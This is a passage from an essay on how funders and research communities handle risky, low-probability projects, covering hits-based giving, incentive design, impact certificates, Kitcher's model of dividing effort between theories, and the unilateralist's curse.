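Funders can accept a higher risk of failure on each project than researchers can because, as the biologist Carl Bergstrom points out, funding agencies can spread their money over many risky projects, while individual scientists usually can't. If a funder supports 100 independent projects that each have a 3% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A researcher who completes ten such projects in a career has only a 26% chance of at least one success.

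Holden Karnofsky called this strategy "hits-based giving" in 2016, comparing it to the way investors back many new companies and make most of their profit from a few. Open Philanthropy, where he then worked, was willing to support projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, as long as success would be valuable enough.

The strategy can fail when reviewers prefer safer proposals. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. The paper warns that automated research may make such problems worse, because it lets researchers adapt faster to what reviewers reward.

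Funders also find it hard to distinguish bad luck from bad judgement. If each project has a 3% chance of success, there is a 40% chance that the first 30 all fail. The chance that every project fails drops to 5% only after about 100 projects. Until then, someone who chooses hopeless projects can plausibly blame bad luck. A funder can learn more quickly by asking applicants to predict early results, such as whether a method will work on a simple case.

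Even a determined funder controls only part of a field. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens notes that agencies such as America's National Science Foundation try to draw scientists into neglected areas, but their influence is tiny compared with that of an imaginary superintendent who could tell everyone what to work on.

### Salaries that do not depend on success

Paying researchers the same salary whether they succeed or fail protects their income, but it can also remove a reason to work hard. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain that employers cannot fully observe how hard someone worked or how risky the project was. When a project fails, the researcher may have taken a worthwhile risk or may have been lazy. Rewarding results encourages effort but also makes researchers cautious.

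Suppose that working hard costs a researcher the equivalent of $10,000, and that someone who doesn't work hard never succeeds. Their employer sees only whether they have found a solution, and can pay a bonus if they have. A hard-working researcher has a 2.5% chance of success on approach A, so a bonus above $400,000 makes the effort worthwhile. The chance on approach B is 0.5%, so the bonus must exceed $2 million. But if the employer offers slightly more than $2 million for any solution, the bonus is worth over $50,000 in expectation on A and only just over $10,000 on B, so everyone chooses A.

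With a fixed salary and no bonus, researchers would be equally willing to choose either approach, but they would have no financial reason to work hard. Most scientists care about more than money, and altruists who want to prevent a catastrophe have a strong reason to work hard regardless of pay. But the problem is still serious for an employer who cannot tell which applicants are altruists.

An employer who can see which approach a researcher has chosen can offer a larger bonus for success on B. But Bergstrom says scientists are averse to risk in their wages, and a risk-averse researcher may still prefer A, because a 0.5% chance of $2 million is worth much less to them than $10,000 for certain. The employer could instead have supervisors inspect experiments and notes, and pay for effort directly. The supervisors would then have to recognise good work on an approach that most of them expect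 to fail.

### Paying for past results

A funder can promise to pay for projects after they succeed, instead of guessing in advance which ones will. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's results. A researcher sells the certificate to an investor to pay for the work, and the investor hopes that a funder will buy it once the results are known.

Suppose a funder promises $10 million for a solution, and a lone researcher on B has a 0.5% chance of finding one. The certificate is then worth $50,000 in expectation. An investor who holds many similar certificates can pay the researcher nearly that much at the start. This gives the researcher a steady income, while the investor bears the risk and has a reason to check that the work gets done.

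Such a market still shares some of the weaknesses of prizes. If the payment goes to whoever solves the problem first, investors will value certificates the way the prize-seekers valued their chances, and will finance 99 people on A for every one on B. Dividing the payment by Shapley value would cause the same crowding on A.

Nobody can see a catastrophe that did not happen, so buyers must pay for something visible, such as a vaccine or a solved technical problem. Investors must also trust that a buyer will appear years later and agree with them about what the result was worth.

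A more dangerous weakness is that the price of a certificate cannot fall below zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 per million and a 90% chance of raising it by 200 per million. On average it raises the risk by 80 per million. The project could still be profitable for an investor, who would collect if it went well and lose only the original payment if it went badly. A buyer can discourage such projects by announcing that it will pay only for the net benefit people could reasonably have expected at the start. But the buyer must then estimate the original odds after the result is known, which brings back much of the guesswork that certificates were meant to avoid.

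### When spreading out does not help

The case for B depends on it working where A doesn't. Suppose instead that both approaches rely on the same theory, so that B can work only if A can too. If the chances are still 50% and 10%, the 66–34 split succeeds 48.6% of the time, less than the 49.7% for putting everyone on A. Two projects that look very different can still rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that governments will have several years' warning.

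Some approaches are too unlikely to work to justify assigning anyone to them. Suppose a third approach, C, had a 0.1% chance of being workable and could succeed only if A and B could not. Its first researcher would add 0.005 percentage points to the chance of success. If 100 people were already split between A and B in the best way, moving one of them to C would lose about 0.09 points and gain 0.005. C would be worth starting only once the field had more than about 210 people. In a group of 100 who would otherwise all work on A, an alternative needs about a 0.3% chance of being workable to justify assigning even one person to it.

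People who choose an unlikely approach have often overestimated its chance of success. If researchers' estimates of that chance vary, those who volunteer will mostly be the ones with the highest estimates. This can benefit the group when too few people would otherwise choose the approach, but the volunteers will overestimate their own contributions. They should take into account that most of their colleagues looked at the same evidence and were less hopeful.

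For a choice between two theories, Kitcher works out when a community should stop dividing its efforts. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, where *q*₁ is larger and the two add up to one. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If people work on both, there is a probability *p* that the true theory overcomes its problems and settles the question, which is worth a smaller amount, *u*₂. Dividing the work is better if

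*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁.

If *p* is a half and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the left side is 0.25*u*₁. When the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the right side is 0.1*u*₁, so the community should keep working on both theories. When they are 90% and 10%, the right side is 0.8*u*₁, so everyone should work on the likelier one. Urgency makes dividing the work less attractive because it increases the value of acting now relative to settling the question later. A group facing a catastrophe within a few years may therefore have to explore less than one with decades to prepare.

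### The unilateralist's curse

In the example, a researcher who is too hopeful about B mainly wastes their own time. Optimism is much more dangerous when one person's action can harm everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take a risky action, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group.

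Suppose five laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the method would help vaccine designers but do more harm than good overall, so its true value is −1. Each laboratory estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Any one laboratory has a 16% chance of publishing. Even if none of them is reckless or selfish, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten laboratories it would be 82%.

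Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position pool their evidence, follow a majority vote, or ask what it would mean if they were the only ones in favour, rather than simply act on their own estimates. In the example, a majority of the five laboratories would favour publishing only 3% of the time. If the laboratories could not communicate and each published only if its estimate was above 2, the chance that any of them published would be 0.7%, but they would also hold back many results worth releasing.

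Someone who follows Kitcher's advice to spread out and finds nobody else working on an approach should ask why. If others stay away because the work would probably fail and damage their careers, that is a reason to consider doing it. If they stay away because they think the work would do harm, their judgement is evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger when many people have considered the work and declined.

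Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member would decide. If publishing had a true value of +1 and each of the five laboratories had a veto, at least one would use it 58% of the time.
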